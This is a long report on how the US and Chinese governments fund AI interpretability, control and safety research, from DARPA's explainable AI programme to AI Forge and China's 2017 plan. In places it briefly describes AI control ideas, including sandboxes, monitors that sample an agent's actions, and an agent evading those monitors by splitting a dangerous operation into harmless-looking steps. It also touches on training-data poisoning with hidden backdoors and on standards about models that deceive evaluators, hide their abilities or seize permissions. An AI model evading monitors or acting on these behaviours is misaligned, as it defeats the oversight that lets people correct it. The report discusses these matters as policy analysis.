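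The best reply to Rudin is that nobody has a short list of rules that can recognise an aircraft in a photograph or answer a question in English, and these were the tasks that made DARPA worry about deep learning. Rudin's group has built image classifiers that justify a decision by pointing to similar parts of known examples, but these still rely on a deep network to measure similarity.

Simple models don't always help people either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) ran experiments in which 3,800 participants used a model to estimate apartment prices. People could predict the output of a short, visible formula better than that of a black box. But they were no better at following the formula when that would have helped them, and they were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at.

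An unfaithful explanation can still be useful to an engineer who checks it. Carnegie Mellon's team used explanation tools to look for classifiers secretly trained to misbehave when a certain pattern appeared, and a person using the tools did better than the automatic detectors of the time. Rudin's objection is strongest where an explanation has to justify a decision to the person affected, and where the data would allow a simple model.

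### Papers and policy

The literature on explainability grew quickly from about 2016, and many surveys partly credit DARPA. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) traces the abbreviation XAI to a 2004 paper and repeats an earlier survey's judgement that it became popular after DARPA took it up. *Explainable AI (XAI) for PHM of Industrial Asset* (2021) notes that web searches for "explainable AI" had jumped since 2016.

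DARPA probably did more to spread the name "explainable AI" than to start the research. Its call for proposals cited LIME, an existing tool for explaining the predictions of any model. SHAP, another such tool, appeared in 2017 and became at least as popular. Both came from the University of Washington, which was not on any of the programme's teams. Deep learning was also spreading into medicine and finance, which would have created a demand for explanations even without the programme.

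The same caution applies to crediting DARPA's programme with influence on regulation. The European Union adopted its data protection law, which started a long argument over whether people have a "right to explanation", four months before DARPA's call. Its AI Act of 2024 gives people a right to an explanation of certain high-risk decisions. Neither law depended on DARPA's programme. In the United States the connection is closer but still loose. The National Institute of Standards and Technology published four principles for explainable AI in 2021, one of which is that an explanation should correctly reflect how the system reached its output. The Pentagon's office for operational testing (DOT&E) was still featuring the programme in *XAI* (2022).

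DARPA described Assured Autonomy, a programme that applies formal verification and other checks to machines that learn, as "an outgrowth" of XAI, and requested $25.6 million for it for 2020. Kitware, a software company on Berkeley's team, has maintained part of the XAI software library with later Pentagon funding. The user testing is probably the clearest example of work that would not have happened without the programme. Machine-learning groups rarely ran experiments with human users on this scale, and few would have worked with psychologists for four years if DARPA had not required it.

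### Mechanistic interpretability

While DARPA's teams tested explanations on users, a small group of researchers at companies tried to work out what individual parts of a network compute. They came to call this mechanistic interpretability. Its best-known founder is Chris Olah, who worked on it at Google, OpenAI and then Anthropic, and co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

When Raytheon's system classified an image as a bicycle, it listed the labelled neurons that had been active. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah and colleagues examined the connections leading into a neuron that responds to cars, and found that it responded to windows in the upper part of its view and wheels in the lower part. This explains how the network combines parts to recognise a car, and anyone can test the explanation by altering those connections. The work was meant for researchers, and Olah and colleagues did not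 promise that an analyst short of time could use it.

The newer field drew few of its people and little of its money from DARPA. Neither Olah nor the companies that funded the work were on any of the twelve teams. The AI safety community knew of DARPA's call from a post on the forum LessWrong, *DARPA accepting proposals for explainable AI*, but the researchers who built the field mostly followed the companies' agenda.

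DARPA's programme and mechanistic interpretability drew on a common source and used some similar methods. DARPA's call cited a 2014 technique by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus for visualising the layers of image networks, which also influenced Olah's work. Charles River's system changed the concepts inside a network one at a time and observed the effect on the output. Mechanistic researchers now routinely do something similar, but they could easily have arrived at it independently, since removing a part to see what it does is an old idea.

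The one substantial link is through MIT, where David Bau worked on matching neurons to concepts. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* lists Bau's research among the programme's efforts. In 2022 Bau and colleagues published a method for locating and editing facts stored in a language model, and the paper became a standard work in mechanistic interpretability. DARPA helped pay for the earlier research, though Bau's MIT colleagues had begun labelling neurons before the programme existed.

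## United States federal plans, from the 2016 strategic plan to AI Forge

In October 2016, two months after DARPA's call for explainable AI, the Obama White House published *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (National Science and Technology Council, 2016), the first overall plan for federally funded AI research. Officials from about a dozen agencies had written it in four months. The council estimated that the government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, and told agencies to concentrate on areas that industry was unlikely to fund.

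The 2016 strategic plan has seven strategies: long-term research, collaboration between people and AI, ethical and legal questions, safety and security, shared datasets, standards and benchmarks, and the workforce. It has no budget or timetable, so it is closer to a priority list than a roadmap. Its two recommendations are to develop a framework for coordinating the research and to study the workforce.

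### What the 2016 plan named

The long-term strategy has nine topics. The first two are data-focused methods for finding knowledge in very large, messy datasets, and perception, meaning machines' ability to make sense of sensor data. Another is theory, which covers what AI systems can and can't do in principle. The others are general-purpose AI, scalable systems, human-like AI, robots, hardware for running AI, and AI for designing hardware. "Human-like" mostly meant learning from a few examples, as people do, and giving explanations that people can follow.

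The safety and security strategy covers explainability, trust, verification, protection against attacks, and long-term safety and value alignment. The long-term part concerns software that might one day rewrite itself. The task force wanted research on systems that check whether they still behave as their designers intended, on ways to confine a system while people evaluate it, on methods for inferring what users value, and on values that a system couldn't remove by modifying itself.

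Russell and colleagues had listed very similar problems the year before. These may have reached the plan through Jason Matheny, who co-chaired the task force as director of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, and had published a paper in 2007 on reducing the risk of human extinction. The evidence for this link is circumstantial, but it would help explain why the plan included long-term safety when speakers at that summer's White House symposia had kept to short-term issues.

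Parts of the safety strategy described work agencies were already doing. DARPA's call for explainable AI came out before the plan, and John Launchbury, who ran the DARPA office responsible for it, sat on the task force. The best match for the rest of the strategy is Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, an NSF programme that opened only in 2023 and that Open Philanthropy partly funded. Little else between 2016 and 2023 seems to have resulted from the plan.

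The plan went through two updates. Before the first, the Trump administration asked for comments, and AAAI (2018), the largest society of AI researchers, praised the original as "a significant document" and commented on each strategy. The *National AI R&D Strategic Plan* (2019) kept all seven strategies and added an eighth, on partnerships between government and industry. Its covering letter refers to an executive order that directed agencies to prioritize AI research in their yearly budgets.

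The Biden administration's 2023 update added a ninth strategy, on international cooperation, and reworded the first to cover "fundamental and responsible" AI research. It dropped the heading on human-like AI and added one on sustainable computing. It also mentioned existential risk from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things people can do. The safety and security strategy kept the same title in all three editions, under presidents of both parties.

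### The yearly budget memos

The yearly budget memos influence spending more than the strategic plan does. They are also shorter, so leaving a topic out is a clearer signal. Each memo covers a fiscal year that starts more than a year after the memo is released.

The top priority in the 2023 memo for fiscal 2025 was "trustworthy" AI. The term covered fairness, privacy and reliability as well as safety, and agencies could fit a wide range of projects under it.

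In its fiscal 2027 memo, issued in September 2025, the White House criticized "unfocused Federal investments weighed down by woke ideology". But the memo is more specific about technical safety research than its predecessor. Its AI paragraph gives priority to "the interpretability, controllability, and steerability of AI systems", adversarial robustness and security, and better AI evaluation. The administration kept much of the earlier agenda's engineering research but dropped its social priorities, and the memo doesn't mention trustworthy AI or threats to democracy.

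The July 2026 memo, for fiscal 2028, treats AI almost entirely as a tool for other sciences. Its central AI priority is the Genesis Mission, a programme President Trump launched in November 2025 to double the productivity of American research within a decade. Kratsios and Vought told agencies to build AI models for particular sciences, prepare data for training them, and connect AI to laboratory robots and instruments.

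The 14-page memo doesn't mention interpretability or adversarial robustness. It uses the word "control" for light, quantum systems and automated experiments, but never for keeping AI systems within limits. Kratsios and Vought said the Genesis Mission should avoid "crowding subfields of AI research where private capital is already abundant." This might be why they left out interpretability, which AI companies fund themselves. But DARPA had just justified funding interpretability by arguing that industry neglected the kind the military needs.

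The memo may have little effect on existing safety programmes. The action plans that the largest agencies had to send the White House cover how they award grants but not how they choose topics. Its effect should appear in the fiscal 2028 budget requests, where a civilian agency that wants money for interpretability will have to justify the request on grounds outside the memo.

### Money for the Genesis Mission

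The Genesis Mission shows how quickly funding can follow a president's priority. The Energy Department announced the mission's first 278 projects in July 2026, eight months after the executive order. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*. The largest is a $60 million, three-year project to build nuclear plants faster and run them more cheaply.

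ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026) describes a second round of larger awards. UA.News' *US DOE announces $159M in AI grants for science*, which summarises a *Science News* report, gives a first-year total of 297 grants worth $434 million. Most of the grants are small and last nine months.

Some of this research would probably have happened anyway. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, for instance, already had the AI assistant for particle accelerators that it will extend to more facilities, though the money may well speed up that work. The department said the first call drew more applications than any it had issued before, but applicants could have attached AI to projects they already wanted to do. Kratsios and Vought seem to have worried about this, because they warned agencies against funding proposals that use AI "without clear justification".

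### New names and cancelled grants

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to test advanced models and write guidance on their risks. In April 2024 Paul Christiano, a former Future of Life Institute grantee, took charge of AI safety at the new institute. More than 200 companies, universities and other groups joined a consortium to help with the institute's research.

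In March 2025 *Wired* reported that NIST had sent consortium members a new cooperative agreement. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted from members, along with work on tracing the origin of content and labelling AI-generated material. It now asked them to help reduce "ideological bias", and the agreement put more weight on economic competitiveness.

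In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2026 an executive order told agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" but did not change the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained that November. *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, a website GovSignals runs for one of CAISI's programmes, now calls the center the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The NSF's AI funding page is titled *Super Intelligence* and describes the agency as a major funder of "SI research". A search of federal grants for "AI safety" will therefore miss some of the relevant work that agencies fund.

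The centre still tests models. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) describes published evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and a preliminary evaluation, done with Britain's AI Security Institute, of the hacking abilities of a third, Kimi K3. This testing is useful but narrower than the original institute's stated purpose.

The cancelled grants did more immediate damage than the new names. Starting in April 2025, the NSF ended more than a thousand grants early, many of them on diversity in science and education. It also said it would stop funding misinformation research that could be used to restrict protected speech. The 2023 budget memo had encouraged work on AI's threats to truth and democracy, so some researchers who had followed one administration's priorities lost their funding under the next. A federal judge later ordered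 agencies to restore grants to researchers at the University of California.

Technical work on AI safety doesn't seem to have been a main target. Still, a doctorate often takes five years or more, and a student who chooses a topic because the government favours it has reason to ask whether the funding will last that long.

### The sentence that led to AI Forge

The administration published America's AI Action Plan in July 2025. One of its 103 recommendations was for DARPA to lead a programme with CAISI and the NSF on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. The plan justified this on the grounds that people often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes it hard to rely on advanced AI in defence. The Action Plan also recommended that the next edition of the strategic plan prioritise the three topics.

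It is less clear how the recommendation got into the plan. The White House had received about 10,000 public comments, and interpretability had become a prominent subject by then. Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, had published an essay that April arguing that the work was urgent.

DARPA's *AI Forge* report quotes the recommendation in a footnote. DARPA then held a workshop in January 2026 with eight leading AI companies, which the report doesn't name, and the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies. The report describes the result as a consensus on the problems that matter most for national security. It lists no university researchers among the participants, although universities would do the work.

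DARPA and the NSF launched the AI Forge programme on 1 June 2026, according to DARPA's announcement, *AI Forge* (2026). They published 15 research challenges, five on each of three topics, and promised to revise them every six months. By October, GovSignals showed a second list with nine challenges and a fourth topic, assurance, which means gathering evidence that a system can be trusted to do a particular job.

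| Topic | First list, June 2026 | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Causes of a model's behaviour; failures that develop over long tasks; automated explanations; tracing the decisions of AI agents; evaluating AI used for scientific discovery | Predicting emerging failures; establishing what caused them |
| Control | Models that defer to people when unsure; records of where components came from; secure sandboxes; correcting agents as they run; tests that predict performance | Enforcing authorised limits; verifying steerability as goals and conditions change; controlling autonomous research |
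| Adversarial robustness | Poisoned training data; attackers that adapt; teams of agents with compromised members; systems that keep learning; credible benchmarks | Withstanding attackers that adapt; staying secure and available after a compromise |
| Assurance | (not a separate topic) | Verifying scientific results beyond human expertise; keeping the evidence for trusting a system up to date |

### What the first list wanted

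The interpretability challenges take up problems that DARPA's earlier programme left unsolved. Many existing methods, such as Grad-CAM's heat maps, can show that some feature of the input mattered to the answer. DARPA now wants to know which internal mechanism caused a decision and how that mechanism will behave under stress. Researchers can test a claim about a mechanism by altering it and seeing whether the decision changes as they predicted.

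A second challenge is tracing failures that appear only after many steps. An AI agent might misread a file early in a task and cause no visible trouble until hours later. DARPA wants methods for finding the original mistake without access to the model's internal workings, which an operator using a company's model often won't have.

DARPA also wants AI to write the explanations, since experts can't analyse every model by hand. Its report warns that this could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that people trust too much. Rudin raised a similar objection to the earlier programme's explanations, and it is encouraging that DARPA has built the warning into the new one. The report proposes verifying the explanations continuously but leaves the research teams to work out how.

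DARPA defines AI control as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent". This broad definition overlaps heavily with alignment. The challenge on sandboxes best fits the narrower meaning of control, because it assumes that the agent inside the sandbox may not be trustworthy.

Checking every action before it happens would make an agent too slow, so DARPA suggests sorting actions by risk. For example, an agent could read ordinary files freely while a monitor checked a sample of its actions afterwards. It would need approval before moving anything between classified networks. The scheme depends on sorting actions correctly, and an agent could defeat it by splitting a dangerous operation into steps that look harmless.

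Another control challenge is to get models to recognise when they can't handle a situation and ask a person for help. DARPA attributes many failures to badly specified goals, or to goals a model learned in training that don't fit a new situation. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described these problems ten years earlier, using a cleaning robot as its example.

The first robustness challenge is poisoned data. DARPA thinks it is probably impossible to guarantee the integrity of training text collected from the internet, and notes that a small, constant number of malicious files can be enough to plant a hidden weakness. This matches an October 2025 experiment by Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, in which about 250 documents were enough for models of very different sizes. DARPA therefore wants ways to limit the damage from bad data instead of relying on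 finding all of it.

In its challenge on continual learning, in which a system keeps learning from new data while in use, DARPA takes the position that the military benefits outweigh the risks. Many safety researchers would dispute this. An enemy who can influence the incoming data can slowly corrupt such a system, and testers can't fully examine a model that keeps changing after they test it. A reasonable alternative would be to study first whether anyone should deploy these systems in combat.

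### How AI Forge chooses projects

DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), the request for information that came out with the first list, describes university projects worth from $750,000 to $3 million or more, each lasting up to a year, with several awards expected annually. A notice from the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, lists AI Forge at $40 million under an agreement with the NSF. The copy published by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, doesn't give the number of years the money covers. Even if all $40 million went to projects, it would pay for only 13 at $3 million each. The total is a bit more than half of what DARPA budgeted for explainable AI, and less than a tenth of the Genesis Mission's first-year grants.

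The request also asked universities to describe their past work on the three topics and rank their interest in each. DARPA received nearly 130 responses and took them as proof of "urgent, nationwide demand". But the responses took little effort to write and committed nobody to a project, so they mainly show that universities want to hear about new funding.

GovSignals' *About AI Forge* describes the selection process. Riverside Research, the nonprofit that administers the forum, sends the call to member universities and passes their submissions to a governing council. The council invites some teams to present at a "Pitch Day" and then picks the winners, and Riverside negotiates their contracts. The budget cap in the first cycle was $1.5 million, including overheads, half the $3 million in the original announcement.

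Each university may submit only one five-page abstract per cycle, on one challenge. A large university with ten interested groups must therefore reject nine itself, and outsiders will probably never see the losing proposals. Lead researchers must be US citizens or permanent residents. Other foreign researchers can take lesser roles with approval, but the rule will still hurt a field that depends so much on immigrants.

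These conditions favour researchers who already work on the topics, because a team must show relevant experience and finish within a year, and a newcomer would find it hard to spend six months learning the subject. The one-year limit also pushes teams towards results they are fairly sure of getting, although DARPA calls its projects "high-risk, high-reward". Myers and Tham found that longer grants encouraged tenured researchers to take risks, and Kratsios and Vought themselves recommended grants of five years or more for ambitious research. A short project is better suited to a narrow test, such as checking whether one interpretability method still works on a larger model.

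### Would the research happen anyway?

DARPA argues that these problems don't pay off quickly enough for companies to work on them, and NSF officials made the same argument at the launch. This seems right for some of the problems, since few commercial customers need an agent that can move between levels of secrecy, or the evidence that a military certification office would require.

The argument is much weaker for the rest. Companies that sell agents have a strong incentive to stop them from leaking data or following an attacker's instructions, and the best-known mechanistic interpretability groups belong to companies. The government was also funding robustness research long before AI Forge. In 2019, DARPA announced a programme on defending AI against deceptive inputs, and IARPA announced one on detecting hidden backdoors in models.

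AI Forge's most distinctive contribution may be access to computing power and the strongest models, which few universities can afford. Teams in the first cycle estimate how much cloud computing and model use they need, and these costs don't count towards the main budget. If the companies provide generous access, university researchers could run experiments they otherwise couldn't. The results should also reach other researchers, because DARPA expects projects to use permissive open-source licences.

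The companies helped choose the problems, though, and will take part in the forum. DARPA also said the companies' national security representatives might advise on the universities' responses. This should keep the research relevant to real systems, but it gives companies influence over how the government studies their products' weaknesses.

Some people in AI safety welcomed the programme. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a LessWrong post, reprinted a letter from the programme's manager, Matthew Marge, and called the project "a crucial step" towards getting alignment research into government and military use. Others may not see that as a gain, because making military AI more reliable reduces accidents but also gives armed forces more reason to deploy it.

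### The first awards and the second list

The first cycle had closed by August 2026, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge*. The forum then had 129 member institutions, no active projects and no published results. DARPA and the NSF don't appear to have announced any winners by early December. That isn't unusually slow, since DARPA's explainable AI teams started work nine months after their program's call for proposals. But more than 16 months after the Action Plan, AI Forge has yet to produce any research that anyone can judge.

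Much of the new assurance topic in the second list comes from the first, which put verifying scientific results under interpretability, where it fitted poorly, and tests for mission assurance under control. The more substantial addition is controlling AI systems that do research and run experiments themselves. The first list included evaluating such systems, but mentioned containing them only as an example in its discussion of sandboxes.

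Several earlier subjects no longer have their own headings, including the origin of software components, teams of agents and continual learning. They might still fit under the broader new ones. "Sustain Secure and Available AI Through Compromise and Disruption", for example, could cover almost any kind of attack.

Revising the list often makes sense because the field changes so fast, and a list from 2016 would be little use to a team choosing a project now. But a one-year project could outlast two versions of the list. Universities may resubmit unsuccessful ideas if they match the new challenges, so some teams will probably rewrite a proposal's introduction without changing its experiments.

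### Documents issued and research done

Interpretability returned to the White House's published priorities in August 2026, when the *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) listed "Interpretability and control" and "Adversarial robustness and AI security" among 12 areas of AI and autonomy. The strategy directs agencies to include a dedicated focus on the technologies it lists, and says it is consistent with the July budget memo, which had left these topics out. It gives no funding amounts and leaves the details to later plans for each technology.

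The Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, examined public evidence up to 27 August 2026 on all 103 recommendations in the Action Plan. It found that the government had completed a public administrative output for seven and partly carried out 54. Work was in progress on another nine, and the institute couldn't verify the remaining 33 from public evidence. Most of the evidence was things like guidance, requests for information, task forces and calls for proposals. The Wilson Center concluded that progress was easiest to show where an agency could satisfy a recommendation by issuing a document.

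The audit doesn't discuss AI Forge, but the programme fits that description well. DARPA has carried out the literal terms of the Action Plan's recommendation by launching a programme on the three topics, and with the two partners, that the plan specified. The plan set no measure of whether the programme improves anyone's understanding of AI systems.

Some completed work began before the Action Plan. According to the audit, the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computers, data and models, has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students. The NSF launched its pilot in January 2024, under Biden, so the Action Plan can be credited at most with continuing it.

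In the July budget memo, Kratsios and Vought told agencies to consider tracking applicants who narrowly missed out on grants alongside the winners, which is close to the comparison Myers made with NIH data. This would be a good way to measure what AI Forge adds. DARPA and the NSF could do the same with the teams that lose at Pitch Day and see how many continue the research anyway. So far, the public record that GovSignals describes for AI Forge covers only the funded projects.

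## China's 2017 AI development plan and its later safety research

On 20 July 2017, nine months after the White House's first strategic plan, China's State Council (the country's cabinet) released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Besides research, it covers areas such as factories, schools, policing and defence. It is a roadmap because the State Council set targets for three dates and told ministries who would carry them out. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by a group of China specialists, gives the targets in English.

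| Year | Research and technology | Core AI industry | Related industries | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion RMB | Over 1 trillion RMB | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory, with some technologies leading the world | Over 400 billion RMB | Over 5 trillion RMB | First AI laws, and the ability to assess and control AI security |
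| 2030 | Leading the world, as its main centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion RMB | Over 10 trillion RMB | More complete laws and ethical norms |

The sums are the size of the industries the planners hoped for. They set no research budget.

The plan lists eight areas of basic theory. Five had clear intended uses: big-data intelligence, which turns raw data into knowledge and decisions; sensing that combines sight, sound and language; hybrid intelligence, in which people and machines work together; swarm intelligence, which here mostly means large numbers of people and machines cooperating over the internet; and the coordination of unmanned vehicles and robots. The planners chose the other three, advanced machine learning, brain-inspired computing and quantum computing, because they might change the whole field.

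Safety appears mostly near the end of the plan, among the supporting measures. The State Council asked for an early-warning system, security tests for algorithms, penalties for abusing data, and methods for evaluating a system's risk, uncertainty and interpretability. It wanted officials to focus on jobs in the near term and social ethics in the long term. Its closest reference to loss of control was "robot alienation", one of the problems it proposed to study with other countries.

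### How the plan reached researchers

The State Council called its arrangement "1+N". The "1" was a new national megaproject for AI theory and widely useful technology, run by the Ministry of Science and Technology. The "N" were existing programmes that had to give AI more support, including the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), which was to back cross-disciplinary work and "free exploration". The NSFC spends about $4.5 billion a year, roughly half as much as its American counterpart, and most of its money has long gone to a few leading universities, according to Stanford SCCEI's *A Handful of Elite Universities Have Dominated China's Basic Science Funding*.

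The industry ministry issued a three-year plan with measurable targets, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) describes as one of several documents adding detail to the 2017 plan. In November 2017 the science ministry picked companies to lead national platforms: Baidu for self-driving cars, Alibaba for city management, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech. The megaproject's first call for proposals, in October 2018, offered about 870 million RMB.

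Companies also help write some funding calls. Shanghai's science and technology commission, 上海市科学技术委员会 (2026), collected topics from companies for a basic research programme and described the companies as setting the exam questions and marking the papers. The first topics were in synthetic biology, but the same procedure would favour AI topics whose results companies already want to buy.

The megaproject is still running. Its office's call for 2026, *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南*, repeats the 2017 targets for 2030 almost word for word, but the research has changed a great deal. One of the call's six two-year tasks is to build AI agents that form scientific hypotheses, design experiments and analyse the results. On safety, the call requires that a larger system can schedule and run these agents safely.

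### One goal, from the plan to the projects

In its 2017 plan, the State Council asked for advanced machine learning with "high interpretative and strong generalization capabilities", meaning systems that people can understand and that still work in unfamiliar situations. The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) later used similar wording in the name of a major research programme on explainable and generalisable next-generation AI methods.

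The programme's guide, *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2026年度项目指南* (2026), lists three core questions. The first is why deep learning works. The foundation wants mathematicians to answer this with theories of what networks can represent, how well they generalise and whether their training converges on a solution. The second is how to combine learning with explicit rules, so that a system needs less labelled data and is easier to explain. The third is how to use the new methods in science.

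Much of the 2026 call is about that last question. The topics in NYU Shanghai's *2026 NSFC Major Research Plan* include quantum physics, the design of stellarators (a kind of fusion reactor), diagnosing disease from tissue samples, and aircraft engines. The topic closest to the 2017 plan's wording is a theoretical framework for the internal dynamics of deep networks. The foundation expected to fund about five "key" projects at around 2 million RMB each over three years, or about $1.4 million in total. It also planned a separate group of integrated projects.

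The State Council's phrase did become a funded programme, but a good part of the money now goes to AI for science. University of Marburg's *China's AI Priorities Reflected in Latest Science Funding Call* (2026) connects this to the government's ambition to lead a global change in how scientists work. The Communist Party's recommendations for the current five-year plan (2026–2030) call for the same thing. The foundation seems to have kept the programme's name but moved its contents towards this newer priority.

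### Did the plan lead or follow?

There is a good case that Chinese planners endorsed a boom that was already happening. DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), written within two weeks of the plan's release, describes self-driving projects at seemingly every mid-sized technology company, investors busy with chatbot startups, and advertisements for AI English lessons on the Shanghai metro. The government had also issued an "Internet Plus" AI plan in 2016, which CSET translated as *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*. iFlytek had been selling speech technology since 1999, so the science ministry took little risk in choosing it to lead on speech.

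The State Council's 2017 plan made it a basic principle that the market should dominate, with companies choosing the technical route. The large language model, the most important development since then, was not one of the plan's eight areas of theory, although natural language processing was on a separate list of technologies. DeepSeek, the company that did most to make Chinese models famous, grew out of a hedge fund and was not on the ministry's list.

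The opposite view is that such documents prompt people to act quickly. The European Chamber's *China's AI Ambitions* notes that State Council papers have traditionally mobilised local governments and private companies. ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01* points out that the slogan "open source and openness" dates from the 2017 plan and that President Xi Jinping used it in a speech in July 2026. But officials are expected to quote earlier plans, so this repetition is weak evidence that the plan affected research.

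Universities probably provide better evidence of the plan's effect. The State Council asked them to create AI departments and majors and to admit more graduate students. In 2019 the education ministry approved AI degrees at 35 universities, and hundreds more followed. The plan may have had its largest effect on universities, which depend on the state for permission and money. Most Chinese safety research now takes place at universities.

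### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the English translators of the 2017 plan translated it as "safe" in one passage and "security" in another.

*The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that studies and promotes AI safety, separates safety from security, meaning the protection of AI systems against attack. When Chinese officials talk about AI safety, they can mean either of these, or keeping a chatbot's answers within the state's content rules, so a count of safety research depends on which meaning is used.

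A February 2024 technical standard for generative AI requires developers to check at least 4,000 samples of their training data, 96% of which must comply. The standard also mentions deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons, but has no concrete measures for them. A benchmark from a government-backed industry alliance also concentrates on content and data security. A small part of it tests whether a model appeals for its own rights or shows hostility to humanity.

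A search of Chinese grants for "AI *anquan*" would therefore return a lot of cybersecurity and censorship work and give little information about research on loss of control. Some of the overlap is real, since data poisoning and attacks on models are both security problems and safety problems. But it makes official totals nearly useless for comparison with other countries, and the best figures come from people who sort the papers by hand.

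### Counting the papers

For its 2024 report, Concordia AI collected safety papers and preprints with substantial Chinese authorship from April 2023 to May 2024. It included only work on frontier models, mostly large language models and AI for science. The collection averaged six papers a month for the first seven months and nearly 15 a month for the next six. Alignment was the most common subject. Interpretability papers were scarce, partly because much of that research used models too small to be included.

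To find research groups, Concordia looked at each paper's last two or three authors, who usually guide the work. It counted a group if one of these authors had at least three papers in the set. Eleven groups qualified, most of them at universities in Beijing and Shanghai. The previous report listed 13, but used a much lower threshold.

By mid-2026 Concordia's database was growing by 50 to 60 papers a month, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, a podcast by Nathan Labenz, who had spent two weeks in the country that July. That is about nine times the six a month in the 2024 report. The podcast's notes give a 2023 rate of "a couple" a month, which would make the increase far larger. Neither comparison accounts for the overall growth of Chinese research on language models, so safety's share of the field may have risen much less.

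### Where the growth came from

State research grants came too late to explain the first jump in the number of safety papers. That number was already rising by December 2023, when, according to Sixth Tone, the first grant programme on the safety of generative AI was announced. Sixth Tone also reported in early 2024 that, in Concordia's view, China had yet to make a major state investment in safety research.

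The grants were also small. Concordia found three NSFC calls that named relevant topics:

- One offered 3 million RMB, with two of its six directions on aligning large models and evaluating their safety.
- One offered 20 million RMB, with one of its 11 directions on data poisoning, hidden backdoors and similar attacks.
- One, run jointly with the phone company China Unicom, offered 2.6 million RMB per project, with value alignment as part of a topic on synthetic speech.

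If the foundation spread the money evenly and funded one speech project, the safety topics would get about 5.4 million RMB, or $750,000. Such small grants probably attracted mainly researchers already working on related topics, as Myers would predict. Some of China's early safety papers came from a Tsinghua group that had long studied attacks on image classifiers and then tried similar attacks on chatbots.

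The state supports far more of this research through salaries. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* reports that the government-backed Shanghai AI Lab accounts for about one in ten papers in Concordia's database. Researchers have hardly any alternative to state funding. China's 2016 charity law places charities under Party leadership, and another law from that year restricts foreign money, so a researcher can't easily find a wealthy donor to fund years of work on an unpopular idea. ChinaTalk puts Western philanthropy for AI safety at $250 million to $600 million a year, and says that independent safety work in China has "basically no money".

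One NSFC scheme might fund unconventional ideas about AI safety, though the foundation would still choose which projects to support. In *国家自然科学基金委员会信息科学部关于征集2026年度重大非共识项目立项建议的通告*, the foundation's information science department invited proposals too disputed to get through ordinary review, at 1 million to 10 million RMB each.

Companies seem to have contributed less. One of Concordia's 11 groups was at ByteDance, but Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that the leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of 857 models (3.6%) from nine Chinese companies, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The companies may have run other tests privately.

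The influence of foreign research is clearest in the choice of topics. Labenz lists Chinese papers on self-replication, deception, and models that behave differently when they notice a test, each with a close Western counterpart. At the launch of a safety hub at Tsinghua University, speakers named centres in Berkeley and London as their models and credited Apollo Research, METR and Britain's AI Security Institute in their slides. Chinese scientists had also been meeting Western ones since 2023, and some later helped to write the Singapore Consensus. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* observes that the commitments 17 Chinese firms signed in December 2024 also closely follow those from that year's Seoul summit.

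The timing of the first jump could be explained by the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, which China attended, or by the public release of Chinese chatbots that August, which gave researchers local models to study. The dates alone aren't enough to tell which. Most likely, the researchers came from state-funded universities and took most of their questions from the international literature.

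### Priorities in late 2026

Official interest in frontier risks has grown since then. The first national AI Safety Governance Framework, published in 2024, included substantial discussion of them, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*. TC260, the standards committee that wrote it, works under China's internet regulator and published the latest edition on 14 September 2026. The new edition covers models that take permissions or resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators and hide their abilities, according to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). SemiAnalysis noted that the new edition places no mandatory duties on developers whose models reach a given level of capability.

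TC260's AI safety working group, chaired by Shanghai AI Lab head Zhou Bowen, first met in March 2026. Days later, TC260 listed agent safety and safety guardrails among its priorities for the year, alongside data security and chatbots that imitate people, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The group's vice-chairs come from bodies such as a police research institute and the national cyber emergency centre, which suggests that the security sense of *anquan* still carries more weight than the safety sense.

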